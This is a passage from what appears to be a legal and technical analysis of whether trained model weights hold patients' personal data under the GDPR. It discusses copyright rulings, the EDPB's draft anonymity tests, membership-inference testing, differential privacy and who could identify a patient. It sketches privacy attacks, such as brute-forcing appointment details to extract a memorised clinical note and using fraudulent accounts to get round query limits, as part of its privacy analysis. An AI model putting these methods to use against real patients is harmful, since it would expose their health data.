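The file would hold the three weights 0.00625, −0.575 and 15. None of them is anyone's age or length of stay, and no single weight belongs to a particular patient. Yet anyone who enters an age of 80 gets a length of stay of exactly 9. With as many weights as patients, the function has stored the patients' data in another form. The earlier model, with two weights for 20,000 patients, could not store their data this way. Both models are functions, so calling a model a function does not settle whether it has kept a particular patient's data.

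The example also supports part of the objection. For an input of 70, the function returns about 5.4 days, although there was no such patient. A stranger who has only the three weights can't tell that 9 is a real patient's stay and 5.4 is not without also knowing that an 80-year-old was in the training data. This is Hamburg's point about checking outputs against the original records. It is a good reason to ask what a holder knows, but not to conclude that the weights contain nothing about the patient.

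The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) builds a relative test on this idea, under which whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the inputs and who can see the outputs. The same weights could contain personal data for a receptionist who knows a patient's appointment details, but none for a user who would never think of entering them. This test suits a query service with a known group of users, but it is hard to apply to weights posted online because nobody can say who will write the inputs.

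### What copyright courts have decided

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, where they have had to decide whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim over the lyrics of nine German songs, brought by GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers in Germany. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), is better known as *GEMA v OpenAI*. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data.

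With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were, and got back clearly recognisable versions. OpenAI replied that users can provoke almost any output, and to prove it wrote a 13-part riddle that made the chatbot assemble lines from two of the songs word by word. The court thought the riddle showed the opposite, because GEMA had needed only simple questions. It also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

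The court then held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court did not need to find a separate record of each song. An MP3 file discards part of the music and is still a copy, and some JPEG files scatter an image's information throughout the file. It also did not matter that the model held only probabilities, or whether the process was called storing or learning. GEMA itself had described the trained model as a static mathematical function that always gives the same probabilities for the same input, so describing a model as a function can support either side.

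A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's pictures. *AI-trening* (Vislie, 2026) examines the differences between the two cases. In July 2026, the Munich court ruled that the music generator Suno owes damages, as *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the court again found that memorisation in the model was a reproduction, directly contradicting the ruling in *Getty*.

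The Munich and London rulings are all first-instance decisions, so none of this is settled. Förster (2026) noted in April that an appeal in *GEMA v OpenAI* was pending, and also cites support for the ruling among German legal scholars. Commentary on the blog TechnoLlama describes some of the reasoning as helpful and some as unconvincing, and suggests that the CJEU might eventually have to decide.

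### Why a copy is not the same as personal data

If a model can contain lyrics without storing them as a separate record, as the Munich ruling held, it can probably contain a clinical note in the same way. The ruling is of little further help here because copyright and data protection law apply different legal tests.

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, while data protection covers what the information reveals about a person. The LG München I had no objection to a model that takes only information from texts, such as grammar or common word choices, because copyright leaves such information free. But the GDPR protects the information that Mia Müller has HIV, even if the model outputs it in words that appear nowhere in her notes. Conversely, a model may copy a phrase like "negative for chest pain" exactly without revealing anything about anyone.

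Copyright law and the GDPR also treat effort differently. The Munich court held that a copy is still a copy even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. Under the GDPR, the effort needed to identify a person can decide whether that person is identifiable. The same clinical note can be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for a stranger, while a copy of a song remains a copy when it moves to another computer.

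A correct diagnosis is also much weaker evidence of memorisation than a reproduced song lyric. A judge can rule out coincidence when a chatbot's answer matches several verses of a song, but a diagnosis may be a single common word, which a model could get right by chance.

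## How can anyone test whether a model is anonymous?

A useful test of anonymity has to distinguish what a model has memorised about a patient from what it would predict for anyone with the same symptoms. The EDPB proposes such a test in its draft Guidelines 02/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026. The consultation closed on 30 October, and no final version had appeared by early December.

### Two approaches and three criteria

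The draft offers two ways to assess anonymity. Under the contextual approach, the hospital considers each party that could get the weights and asks what that party knows and can do. This follows the legal standard closely, but the hospital may overlook something, such as a dataset the company bought last year. Under the simplified approach, the hospital ignores differences between the parties and assumes that someone with the weights will be able to use any realistic technique that exists for identifying patients.

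The simplified approach can be stricter than the law. The EDPB stresses that this approach is a convenience for whoever anonymises the data, so a patient who shows that a file fails it has not yet proved that the file is personal data. A hospital can also combine the two approaches, for example by finding a possible attack under the simplified approach and then checking whether the company could realistically carry it out. Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice for weights that anyone can download.

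Both approaches use the same three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data to other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person from the data.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to check whether the failure lets anyone identify a patient.

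Isolation and linkage mainly concern data with a separate record for each person. A nearest-neighbour model stores such records, but most weights files don't, so No Inference is usually the criterion that matters. The EDPB treats AI models as aggregate data that represents correlations in the original records, but aggregates can still reveal information about individuals. In one of its examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report gives a total of €480,000 for the five who work in one team. Anyone who has both reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Similarly, someone could enter what they already know about a patient into a model and see what else it outputs.

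### Comparing models with and without the patient

An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and relies on the data under assessment rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. In the EDPB's example, someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement is not, because the inference relies on what people in general like.

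Ideally, a tester would trace how a model arrives at an inference, but this is rarely possible with a large model, so the EDPB suggests the with-and-without comparison. In its notation, D is the original data, D′ is the same data with everything about one person removed, and A is the process applied to the data, here training. The tester compares the models A(D) and A(D′). If an inference about that person works equally well with both, it comes from the population, but if it works only with A(D), it relies on the person's own data.

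The earlier model of three patients, aged 40, 60 and 80, shows how this works. It returned their exact stays of 2, 3 and 9 days. Without the 80-year-old, the simplest function that fits the other two patients is

predicted days = 0.05 × age

This gives 4 days for an age of 80, so the inference that the 80-year-old stayed 9 days depends on that patient's own record. In the two-weight model fitted to 20,000 patients, removing the same record would typically change the prediction by less than a thousandth of a day.

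The comparison is more useful when the model's output is a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic enters the age, weight and symptoms of a woman whose records were in the training data, and the model estimates a 70% chance that she has diabetes. If a model trained without her records also gives 70%, the estimate comes from other patients. The clinic still has to treat the estimate as information about her, but it is no reason to classify the weights as her personal data. If the estimate is 70% with her records and 10% without them, the weights have retained something about her.

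Under the draft guidelines, making ordinary medical predictions is not a reason to treat a model as personal data. This removes much of the difficulty with the EDPB's 2024 opinion, which, read literally, could have made almost every useful diagnostic model personal data.

Because training involves chance, testing whether a patient's data affects a model requires several models trained with that data and several trained without it. Repeating this for each of 20,000 patients would take at least 20,000 additional training runs. Knolle and colleagues avoided this by testing every patient with the same 200 models, each trained on a random half of the patients. A hospital can do this with a small model, but could hardly do it with a language model that takes weeks to train.

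A tester must also decide how large a difference matters. Nearly every training record left some trace in Knolle's random forests, though many of the effects were probably tiny. The EDPB refers in a footnote to a "significantly different" belief about the person, "on which an action could turn", but doesn't define this further. If a tester needs 200 models to detect a difference, it may be too small for anyone to act on.

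Removing a patient's data can also be difficult, because the EDPB's footnote requires the removal of all data relating to the person, and a hospital might struggle to find it all in free text. For example, a mother's notes may mention her son's epilepsy, so deleting only the son's file would leave information about him in D′. Both models might then reproduce it, and the tester could mistake it for general medical knowledge.

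### If the records no longer exist

Research environments often delete their copy of patient records after training. This protects patients, but it also prevents anyone from retraining the model without a particular person's records. As a fallback, the EDPB offers a rebuttable presumption. If the developer shows that an inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population, the inference is presumed not to have relied on the person's data, though others can try to rebut this.

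A hospital might show, for instance, that a model trained on another hospital's patients also predicts diabetes from the same symptoms. This would work for common illnesses with typical symptoms, but not for an unusual combination of diagnoses, because there are no comparable patients. Even then, showing that an inference could have come from the population doesn't show that it did. Someone who wants to rebut the presumption may also need records that the developer deleted.

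Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model before release, finds no significant leakage across the training records, and later deletes those records. A person then withdraws consent and asks the company to erase their data. The company can learn little about this person's data from the old test, and it cannot run a new one without the records. Testing before deletion is therefore much safer than relying on the fallback. The EDPB also expects developers to document their tests and keep the documentation, so that others can at least review the work.

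### One exposed patient is enough

Like the 2024 opinion, the draft requires the risk of identification to be insignificant for every individual in the data, though it doesn't require equal protection for everyone. If data on some people is anonymous and data on others is not, the EDPB wants the whole dataset treated as containing personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. The hospital could remove the problematic rows from a spreadsheet, but it can't do this with weights because one patient's influence may be spread over millions of them. A single exposed patient among 20,000 could therefore make the entire file personal data.

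If the hospital found and removed the most exposed patients' records and trained the model again, other patients could become exposed. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues removed the 10% of records most vulnerable to membership inference and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe became vulnerable. A likely reason is that a record stands out only in comparison with others, so once the most unusual records are gone, the next most unusual stand out instead.

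The EDPB's Example 20 limits the rule about single individuals. In the example, someone uses data on all the employees of a big organisation to infer their salaries. The inference succeeds for only one employee, and whoever makes it can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that this does not violate No Inference, because a technique does so only if its results are accurate and certain enough to treat someone differently.

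By the same reasoning, a model could pass the test even if it produced one patient's true diagnosis among thousands of false ones, as long as nobody could tell which was true. But some attacks reveal which results to trust, as the membership test described earlier could for the few people it flagged. A developer whose model exposed patients in this way could not rely on Example 20.

### Judging a model by how its developer built it

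The EDPB requires documentation of testing but doesn't explain how to design a test or how much its result proves. Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence a developer could offer. Indirect evidence concerns how the developer built the model, empirical evidence comes from attacking the model, and formal evidence is a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about anyone.

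Indirect evidence is the easiest to gather. Findata, the Finnish authority that gives researchers access to health and social data, has a 28-question form for anyone who wants to take a trained model out of a secure environment. The questions cover the model, its training data, its performance, its intended use, any privacy techniques and whether its resistance to attacks has been tested. Findata then uses a risk-based assessment to check whether the model is anonymous.

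The French data protection authority, the CNIL, uses similar information to decide whether an attack test is necessary. According to its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), warning signs include names or exact dates of birth in the training data, duplicated or unusual records, and a large number of weights for the amount of data. One example is a model that predicts patients' risk of lung cancer from air pollution. The data include few patients from some areas, which the CNIL considers enough to require an attack test. It adds that a test may still be needed when there are no warning signs.

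The clearest warning sign is a gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Suppose a model diagnoses 95% of its training patients correctly but only 85% of new ones. An attacker could guess that a patient was in the training data whenever the model gets the diagnosis right. This would flag 95% of the training patients and 85% of the others, which is slightly better than chance. Brännvall and colleagues cite a proof by Yeom and colleagues that this attack always gains an advantage equal to the gap, here 10 percentage points. A model with no gap can still leak information about a few memorised patients, because the gap is an average and they would barely affect it.

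The University of Helsinki's *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?* reports a study that found that models trained on larger datasets are also less vulnerable, but that effectively eliminating the risk would take impractically large datasets. A hospital therefore can't assume its model is anonymous just because it was trained on many patients' data.

Indirect evidence is most convincing for very simple models. Brännvall and colleagues imagine a hospital that releases a logistic regression with only a few weights, trained on several thousand patients and almost as accurate on new patients as on those. The hospital argues that it doesn't need to run any attacks on the model. Its argument seems reasonable, given how little Knolle's team found in a logistic regression, but it would be much weaker for a language model with billions of weights.

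### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack is strong evidence that a model leaks, unless it succeeded by chance or because the test was badly designed. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the attack may have been too weak to find anything.

Brännvall and colleagues illustrate this with a membership test that has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In their example, the tester runs it on 1,000 of the records used in training. Even if the model leaks nothing, the test will flag one record on average, with an 8.0% chance of flagging three or more and a 1.9% chance of flagging four or more. The usual statistical convention accepts false alarms in up to 5% of tests, so the tester can report leakage only if the test flags at least four records.

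Now suppose the model really does expose three of these patients, and the test catches all three. The tester still needs a fourth flag, which can only be a false alarm among the other 997 records. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^997 ≈ 63%

In the remaining 37% of cases, the tester would report no significant leakage from a model that exposes three people.

Real attacks don't recognise every exposed patient. If an attack recognises only half of them, there must be at least 12 exposed patients for the tester to have a 95% chance of detecting leakage. If it recognises one in ten, there must be at least 67. The tester usually doesn't know what share the attack recognises.

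If the test flags one of the 1,000 records, as expected by chance, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.37% of the records are exposed, assuming the attack never misses an exposed record. If the 1,000 records were a random sample of the hospital's 20,000 patients, up to 74 patients could be exposed.

With 10,000 records, the same test can reliably detect leakage only if it affects at least about 13 people. With 100,000 records, that number rises to about 36. Testing more records can therefore reveal leakage that affects a smaller share of people, but more people must be exposed before the test reliably detects it, because there are also more false alarms. The legal standard protects each person, so this kind of test can't show on its own that a model meets it. A test that never gave false alarms would do better, but even that could miss three exposed people in 1,000.

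An attack can also fail because the tester prepared it badly. If the attack relies on imitation models, its success depends on the data used to train them. In one study cited by Brännvall and colleagues, an attack on a language model identified 18.9% of the training records, at a false alarm rate of 1%, when the imitation model was trained on text from the same source as the real model's training data. With similar text from another source, it identified 4.9% at the same false alarm rate.

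A report that gives only an average can also hide the person at greatest risk. In another study they cite, an attack identified one record 99.9% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At the same false alarm rate, it identified only 4% of the records across the whole dataset.

The CNIL warns that a model's resistance to one attack technique doesn't show that it resists others. A membership test needs only the model's outputs, so testers often use much the same test for a query service and for a weights file. But researchers have sometimes reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a classifier's weights, and a membership test would not reveal that this is possible. The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones.

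The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that adapts a general language model to write medical reports, using pseudonymised reports from its own patients. In response to simple questions, the model reveals personal data from the public text it was first trained on. The hospital can stop there and assume that its patients' data is just as easy to extract, or it can test stronger attacks to find out how exposed that data is. Either way, the model is not anonymous, but the safeguards it needs depend on whether the exposed data is already public or comes from medical files.

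### Testing the test

A laboratory that checks meat for drug residues must know the smallest residue its method can detect. EU rules allow it to use a screening method only if that method passes at most 5% of the samples that should fail. Brännvall and colleagues want similar validation for privacy tests. Test reports would include the smallest leak the test can reliably find, whether the test tends to over- or underestimate leakage, and how uncertain the result is. Theirs is a position paper without new experiments, and their institute, RISE, helps develop a privacy testing tool, so they have some interest in the subject. Their argument still holds, because a hospital that reports "no leakage found" without these figures gives a regulator very little to assess.

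A tester can check that an attack works by trying it on a model known to leak, as Stibbe and colleagues did with their deliberately overfitted model. The tester can also add invented records, called canaries, to the real model's training data. The attack's failure to find real patients means little if it can't find the canaries either. That failure is more convincing if the attack finds most of the canaries, though the tester still has to assume that the patients at risk resemble them.

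The tester also needs a fair comparison group. If all the training records date from before 2022 and all the other records are newer, an attack can tell them apart by date without using any information from the model. The best solution is to set aside a random group of patients before training. A hospital that hasn't done this by the time it wants to release the model may have to retrain it.

The law limits residues in meat, so a laboratory knows what its method has to detect. Nobody has set such a limit for leakage from a model. Even with a perfectly validated test, the hospital would therefore know how much the model leaks, but not whether that is too much.

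### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a training process, so it doesn't depend on guessing which attacks someone might try. In ordinary training, the 80-year-old's nine-day stay moved the weight w by 0.0032. At each step of the most common private method, the training program caps how far any single record can move the weights, for instance at 0.001, then adds random noise to the combined change from a group of records. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular patient contributed.

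Using the EDPB's notation, let O be any set of models that training might produce. The process A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person,

Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in O] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit. If ε and a second parameter, δ (delta), are both 0, each possible training result has the same probability whether or not the person took part, so the model can't reveal anything about their participation. A larger ε allows a larger difference between those probabilities. δ is the probability that the limit fails, which developers set very low. The calculations below omit it.

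The definition of differential privacy compares the same two situations as the EDPB's test, a model trained with a person's data and one trained without it. But the EDPB's test concerns one model, one person and one inference, while differential privacy covers every person and every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Protection against future attacks is especially valuable for weights posted online, since the hospital can't recall them when someone finds a better attack.

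Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a woman was in the training data. Whatever the insurer learns from the model, differential privacy limits the new odds to e^ε times the old ones. If ε is 1, the odds can rise to at most about 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. If ε is 8, they can rise to at most about 2,981 to 99, or 96.8%.

| ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% |
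|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. With an ε of 8, the guarantee still allows the insurer to become almost certain, so the hospital would need other evidence that this doesn't happen. An attack test can provide some. The true leakage lies between the amount a successful attack finds and the maximum the guarantee allows. If an attack finds more than that maximum, the program or the calculation must contain a mistake.

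The stated ε can also understate the risk. If a hospital trains four models on the same patients with an ε of 1 each, the combined limit can be as high as 4. An attacker who had all four models might then raise a belief from 1% to 35.5%. The same can happen if the guarantee covers single images and a patient has four X-rays in the dataset. Anyone relying on a low ε has to check whether it applies to a record or to a person.

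Differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences about the population, which the EDPB accepts as well. If a model shows that smokers have a higher risk of cancer, people can apply this to any smoker, whether or not they were in the data. The guarantee may also fail to protect people whose relatives are in the data. A sister's genetic results could reveal something about a patient even if the patient's own records had no influence on the model.

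### What it costs in accuracy

Noise makes models less accurate. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and concluded that medical models can remain clinically acceptable with an ε of about 10. With an ε of about 1, accuracy often fell substantially, especially for small or varied datasets. In one study of brain scans, accuracy was 90.1% without differential privacy, 90% with an ε of 10 and 81.6% with an ε of 1. But the ε of 10 that preserved accuracy in that study guaranteed almost no privacy by itself, because it would allow a belief to rise from 1% to 99.6%.

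More recent work shows that the accuracy lost to privacy protection depends heavily on the starting point for training. Developers often start with a model already trained on other images. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The table shows how well the finished models recognised five findings. Here AUROC measures diagnostic performance rather than the success of an attack, so a higher score is better, and 0.5 is still no better than guessing.

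| Starting point | Average AUROC without differential privacy | Average AUROC with ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Labelled everyday images (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| Other chest X-rays, without differential privacy | 0.871 | 0.821 |

A model that has already learned to read chest X-rays needs to learn less from the new patients, so the noise reduces its performance less. However, the guarantee for the best result in the table covers only the new patients. The starting model learned from 153,255 X-rays of other patients without any guarantee, and the final weights may still reveal something about them. Protecting those patients as well reduced the average score from 0.821 to 0.772. The guarantees also cover single X-rays, so someone with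 several in the data has less protection than the stated ε suggests.

The differences were largest for the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training X-rays. The score fell from 0.885 to 0.594 when the starting point was everyday images, which would make the model almost useless. It fell only from 0.943 to 0.905 when the starting point was chest X-rays. A hospital with 20,000 patients is probably closer to this dataset than to the other four, which had 77,870 to 137,902 training X-rays.

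Choosing a looser limit doesn't always recover much accuracy. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), a model first trained on everyday images scored 0.888 without differential privacy, 0.766 with an ε of 8.6 and 0.745 with an ε of 1.0. Most of the loss came from introducing differential privacy, and the much stronger limit lowered the score only slightly further. This is the opposite of the brain scan result, so a hospital would have to try several values of ε on its own data before deciding that strong protection reduces accuracy too much.

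The loss may also affect some patients more than others. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only a minority of studies had checked this, and several of those reported wider gaps in performance between groups. One reason to expect such gaps is that a model learns about a rare disease from a few unusual records, whose influence differential privacy has to limit most. The patients who most need protection may therefore also get less accurate diagnoses.

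### How low would ε have to be?

*How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, 2025) describes earlier work showing that developers can use differential privacy to train "provably anonymous" systems. The proof establishes a limit, set by the parameter ε, on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Whether a model within that limit counts as anonymous under the GDPR is a separate legal question.

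The EDPB does not mention differential privacy in the draft guidelines and sets no threshold for how much a belief may change. The CNIL recommends training methods that guarantee "acceptable levels" of differential privacy, but gives no number. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set one. They report that NIST, the US standards institute, treats values below 1 as reasonable and warns that values near 20 do not always give meaningful protection. NIST offers these only as loose starting points, and they have no legal force in the EU.

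A single number for all medical models would be hard to justify, because what membership reveals depends on who is in the dataset. With an ε of 1, the insurer's belief could rise from 1% to 2.7%. That would hardly matter if the data covered all of a hospital's patients, but if it covered only people with cancer, the insurer might consider 2.7% enough to ask for a medical examination or charge a higher premium.

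## Who could identify a patient from the weights, holder by holder?

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft medical reports, and the model has retained a passage from Mia Müller's notes that mentions her HIV infection. The hospital removed patients' names before training, but if someone enters her date of birth, the date of her last visit and her doctor's name, the model continues with that passage, much as the family-practice model described earlier did.

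The file therefore relates to Mia. To identify her from it, a holder needs access to the model, the details that make it produce the passage, and some reason to believe that the output is real. A holder who lacks one of these may be able to get it from someone else. The EDPB counts such help, even through a chain of people, among the holder's means if it is likely enough.

### The hospital and its contractor

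The weights are personal data for the hospital, because it has everything it needs to identify patients from them. It could use a short program to enter the appointment details of all 20,000 patients and compare the model's answers with their notes. Deleting the copy of the notes used for training would not change this, because the hospital still needs the originals to treat people. No law stops a hospital from knowing who its own patients are.

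Suppose the hospital pays a computing firm to store and run the model on its instructions. The firm has the file but no patient records, and may be unable to identify Mia. The EDPB's draft guidelines still apply the hospital's perspective to the firm, because the hospital decides what happens to the data. The file is therefore personal data for both, and the firm is a processor. The guidelines treat an agency that analyses customer records for an online retailer the same way.

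One reason the EDPB gives for this rule is that the GDPR places some duties directly on processors, and these duties have to work together with the contract between the two parties. A processor mainly has to follow instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches to the controller, and the firm can do all of this without knowing whose data it has. This weakens any objection the firm could base on *EDPS v SRB*, where the CJEU ruled that a body that can't identify people is exempt from duties that depend on knowing who they are.

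The rule could have an odd result if the firm secretly copied the weights to build its own product. The firm would then be deciding for itself how to use them, so its own perspective would apply, and it could argue that the copy was anonymous. A court would probably reject this argument because the firm made the copy while it held the weights for the hospital, but the guidelines do not cover this situation.

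### An independent company

The company in the running example received the weights for its own use, so its means of identifying a patient count. The same is true of the independent research institute in the EDPB's hospital example.

The company has the file on its own computers, so it can run the model as often as it likes. Suppose an employee knows Mia's date of birth and her doctor, but not when she last visited the hospital. If the visit was within the past three years, there are 1,095 possible dates, and a program could try them all without anyone outside the company noticing. The real passage might stand out because the model would give it an unusually high probability.

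A lack of expertise would not help the company much. Brännvall and colleagues read the guidelines as covering any published attack that a holder could run or pay someone else to run. According to the EDPB, most known techniques need few resources and work on ordinary hardware, and AI agents will probably make them cheaper still. The information needed to use them can be much harder to get. Someone who knew none of the three details would face 80 years of birth dates, three years of visits and perhaps 200 doctors:

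29,200 × 1,095 × 200 ≈ 6.4 billion combinations

Even if one of these people produced the passage, they would still have to find out whose diagnosis and date of birth it contained.

The result depends on what else the company has. If it only develops models and has no realistic way to get information about the hospital's patients, the weights may be anonymous for it. A company that also sells appointment software to local doctors could have all three details for many of the same people. It probably stores those details on the doctors' behalf and isn't allowed to use them for its own purposes. To treat the weights as anonymous, it would have to argue that the law rules out this way of identifying Mia.

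One of the company's developers could also be Mia's neighbour. The EDPB lists neighbours, friends, colleagues and rogue employees among the people who may matter, though it doesn't require every assessment to cover all of them. In one of its examples, a research institute has a table of patient data that is dangerous only if it reaches someone who knows that a particular person is in it. The institute accepts that the table might leak, but considers it extremely unlikely that the patients' friends or relatives would receive it. Its own staff had not treated the patients. A small company in another country could reason the same way. A company with thousands of employees in the hospital's own city would find this harder, since one identifiable patient is enough.

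### Passing the weights on

The company's position changes if it intends to share the file. Under the EDPB's guidelines, data is personal for a transfer and for the recipient's later use if the holder is reasonably likely to transfer it and no one can rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying someone. The data then also becomes personal, indirectly, for the sender, as in *Scania*. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU referred only to a "potential subsequent transfer", so the EDPB's wording is slightly more favourable to a company that keeps the file to itself.

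The company might build the weights into software and sell copies to other hospitals. A hospital in the next town will have treated some of the same patients, and its files may include letters from their previous doctors. The company could hardly rule out that this hospital would recognise a patient.

Brännvall and colleagues report a similar case from Sweden, where the data protection authority examined a plan by two healthcare providers to train a model together. The authority could not rule out that each would gain access to the other's personal data. A provider with the finished model and its own training records could try to work out who else was in the training data, or what their records contained. The authority limited its conclusion to that project's conditions, but a customer with its own patient records is in much the same position.

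The guidelines don't make clear whether the file becomes personal data for the company when it plans the sale or only when it hands over a copy. A company that acquired the weights to sell them should probably assume the earlier date, since the transfer is likely from the start.

### The clinic

The clinic has the least access to the model but may be the most likely to identify Mia, because it treats some of the hospital's patients. A doctor there who wants help with a letter might enter Mia's date of birth, her last hospital visit and her specialist's name, and get back, without looking for it, a diagnosis she had not disclosed to the clinic.

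If the query service allowed only 50 queries a day, trying 1,095 visit dates would take 22 days. Users can get round such limits by opening more accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite a provider's report that people trying to copy its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. A query limit would not protect Mia if the doctor already has all three details, because he would need only one query. A filter that blocks passages copied from the training data would protect her better.

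An answer about Mia is personal data for the clinic, which knows who she is. It is less clear whether the weights are personal data for the clinic, because it never receives them. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the guidelines don't specify whether to assess a model's weights or its answers. For the clinic, the answers seem the better choice, since they are all it can store, pass on or delete.

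The clinic's knowledge also affects whoever runs the service. If the company runs it, the company is giving information to people who can identify Mia, much as Scania did with its truck numbers. The answers are then also personal data for the company, at least indirectly, even if nobody there would recognise her. The company could reply that this applies only to the answers, not to the file. But the answers come from the file, and the company has chosen to offer them to people who know the patients.

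### Anyone who downloads the file

Once the weights are on the public internet, nobody can list the holders. The EDPB starts from the position that anybody may be able to access public data. A student abroad who has never heard of the hospital might download the file, but so might Mia's former husband, who still has some of her appointment letters, or an insurer with a record of her claims.

For the student, the file may well be anonymous. The former husband needs only a computer and the letters to identify the patient. He might not have duties under the GDPR, which does not cover purely personal or household activities. His means still count in deciding whether the file is personal data for whoever posted it, because the relevant means include those of the people likely to obtain it, as in *OC v Commission*. Posting the weights therefore discloses personal data, even if the company that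 posts them could not identify anyone itself.

The student's position could also change. Posting a modified version of the model would make the student a publisher too. If someone released prompts that bring out patients' notes, along with the patients' names, the student would no longer need to know anything about the patients in advance. The EDPB recommends leaving a safety margin for such changes when assessing what particular holders can do.

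### Would a ban on identifying patients help?

Under *Breyer*, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it and the risk of identification is therefore insignificant in practice. The hospital might hope that forbidding the company to look for patients is enough to make the weights anonymous for the company.

The EDPB accepts that people generally obey the law, so a statutory ban can rule out a means of identification. This assumption can be rebutted by evidence of a concrete risk, such as evidence that nobody enforces the ban, that the gains from breaking it outweigh the likely penalty, that the data is poorly protected, or that people have ignored the ban in similar situations. In one example, a media company shares data with a public authority and keeps the identifying information on its own outdated servers. The data is anonymous for the authority, which will not break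 into the servers, but not for criminals abroad, who might intercept the data and break in.

A licence term that forbids searching the weights for patients is only contractual, and the EDPB does not treat it as a prohibition by law. The parties can change or ignore it. It can support technical measures if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but it cannot replace them. The hospital would find it hard to verify compliance because it can't see what happens on the company's computers. The term works better for a query service, whose provider can record the queries. It is close to useless for a public file, since the hospital doesn't know who has the file.

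A legal ban on identification can help show that data is not personal only if the ban applies whether or not the data is already personal. The GDPR's own ban on extracting Mia's diagnosis without a legal basis doesn't meet this condition. If it were enough, hardly any data would be personal for a law-abiding holder who had not yet identified anyone. The reasoning would also be circular, because the GDPR would stop applying as a result of its own prohibition.

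### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025) contains such a ban. It lets companies and researchers apply to public bodies for permits to reuse health data, including for training AI. Most of the rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic and clinical trial data follow two years later.

Article 61(3) forbids anyone who obtains health data through this system from re-identifying the people concerned or trying to. The ban covers anonymous statistics as well as coded records. The maximum fine is €20 million or, for a business, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Authorities can also exclude offenders from the system for up to five years. These penalties are large enough to deter most companies, at least if someone is likely to notice a breach.

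The ban covers only those who obtain data under the regulation. If a company trained a model on data it obtained with a permit and later searched the weights for Mia, it would probably break the ban, because her data was included. A clinic that bought the model, or a person who downloaded the weights, would not be covered just for having them. The company in the running example would not be covered either, because it got its file directly from the hospital.

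The European Union added safeguards to the ban. Permit holders must work in a secure processing environment, a computer system that only named people can use and that records what they do. If they need coded records, the key stays with the public body or a trusted third party. Before they download anything, the public body must check that the download contains no personal data (Article 73(2)).

This check would make little sense if the ban on re-identification were enough to make data anonymous for permit holders. The ban also covers coded records, so those would count as anonymous too, and permit holders could take them away. The European Union regulation describes permit holders as controllers of personal data while they work on coded records, even though they lack the key and may not re-identify anyone. This suggests that lawmakers did not think a ban and a missing key were enough to make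 data anonymous. But they adopted the regulation about seven months before *EDPS v SRB*, so they could not take the ruling into account.

Anyone who wants to take a trained model out of such an environment will therefore have to show that the weights are anonymous. Article 73(2) gives no method for checking this. Brännvall and colleagues note that an established handbook for checking research results covers tables, graphs and regressions but not machine learning models. They also cite interviews at 20 secure environments, which found no guidelines or mature tools for assessing models.

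It is also unclear whose means of identification the public body should consider. Article 61(4) requires permit holders to publish their results, normally within 18 months, and allows only anonymous data in them. If a weights file counts as a result, the check has to cover everyone who might download it, not just the company that applied for the permit. A model would then fail the check if it reproduced Mia's notes for her former husband.

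### Does a model inherit the anonymity of its training data?

Suppose the company trains the model on the hospital's coded records inside a secure environment, without ever receiving the records. It has no key and cannot bring in outside data. If the records are anonymous for the company under these conditions, it may seem that the model must be anonymous too.

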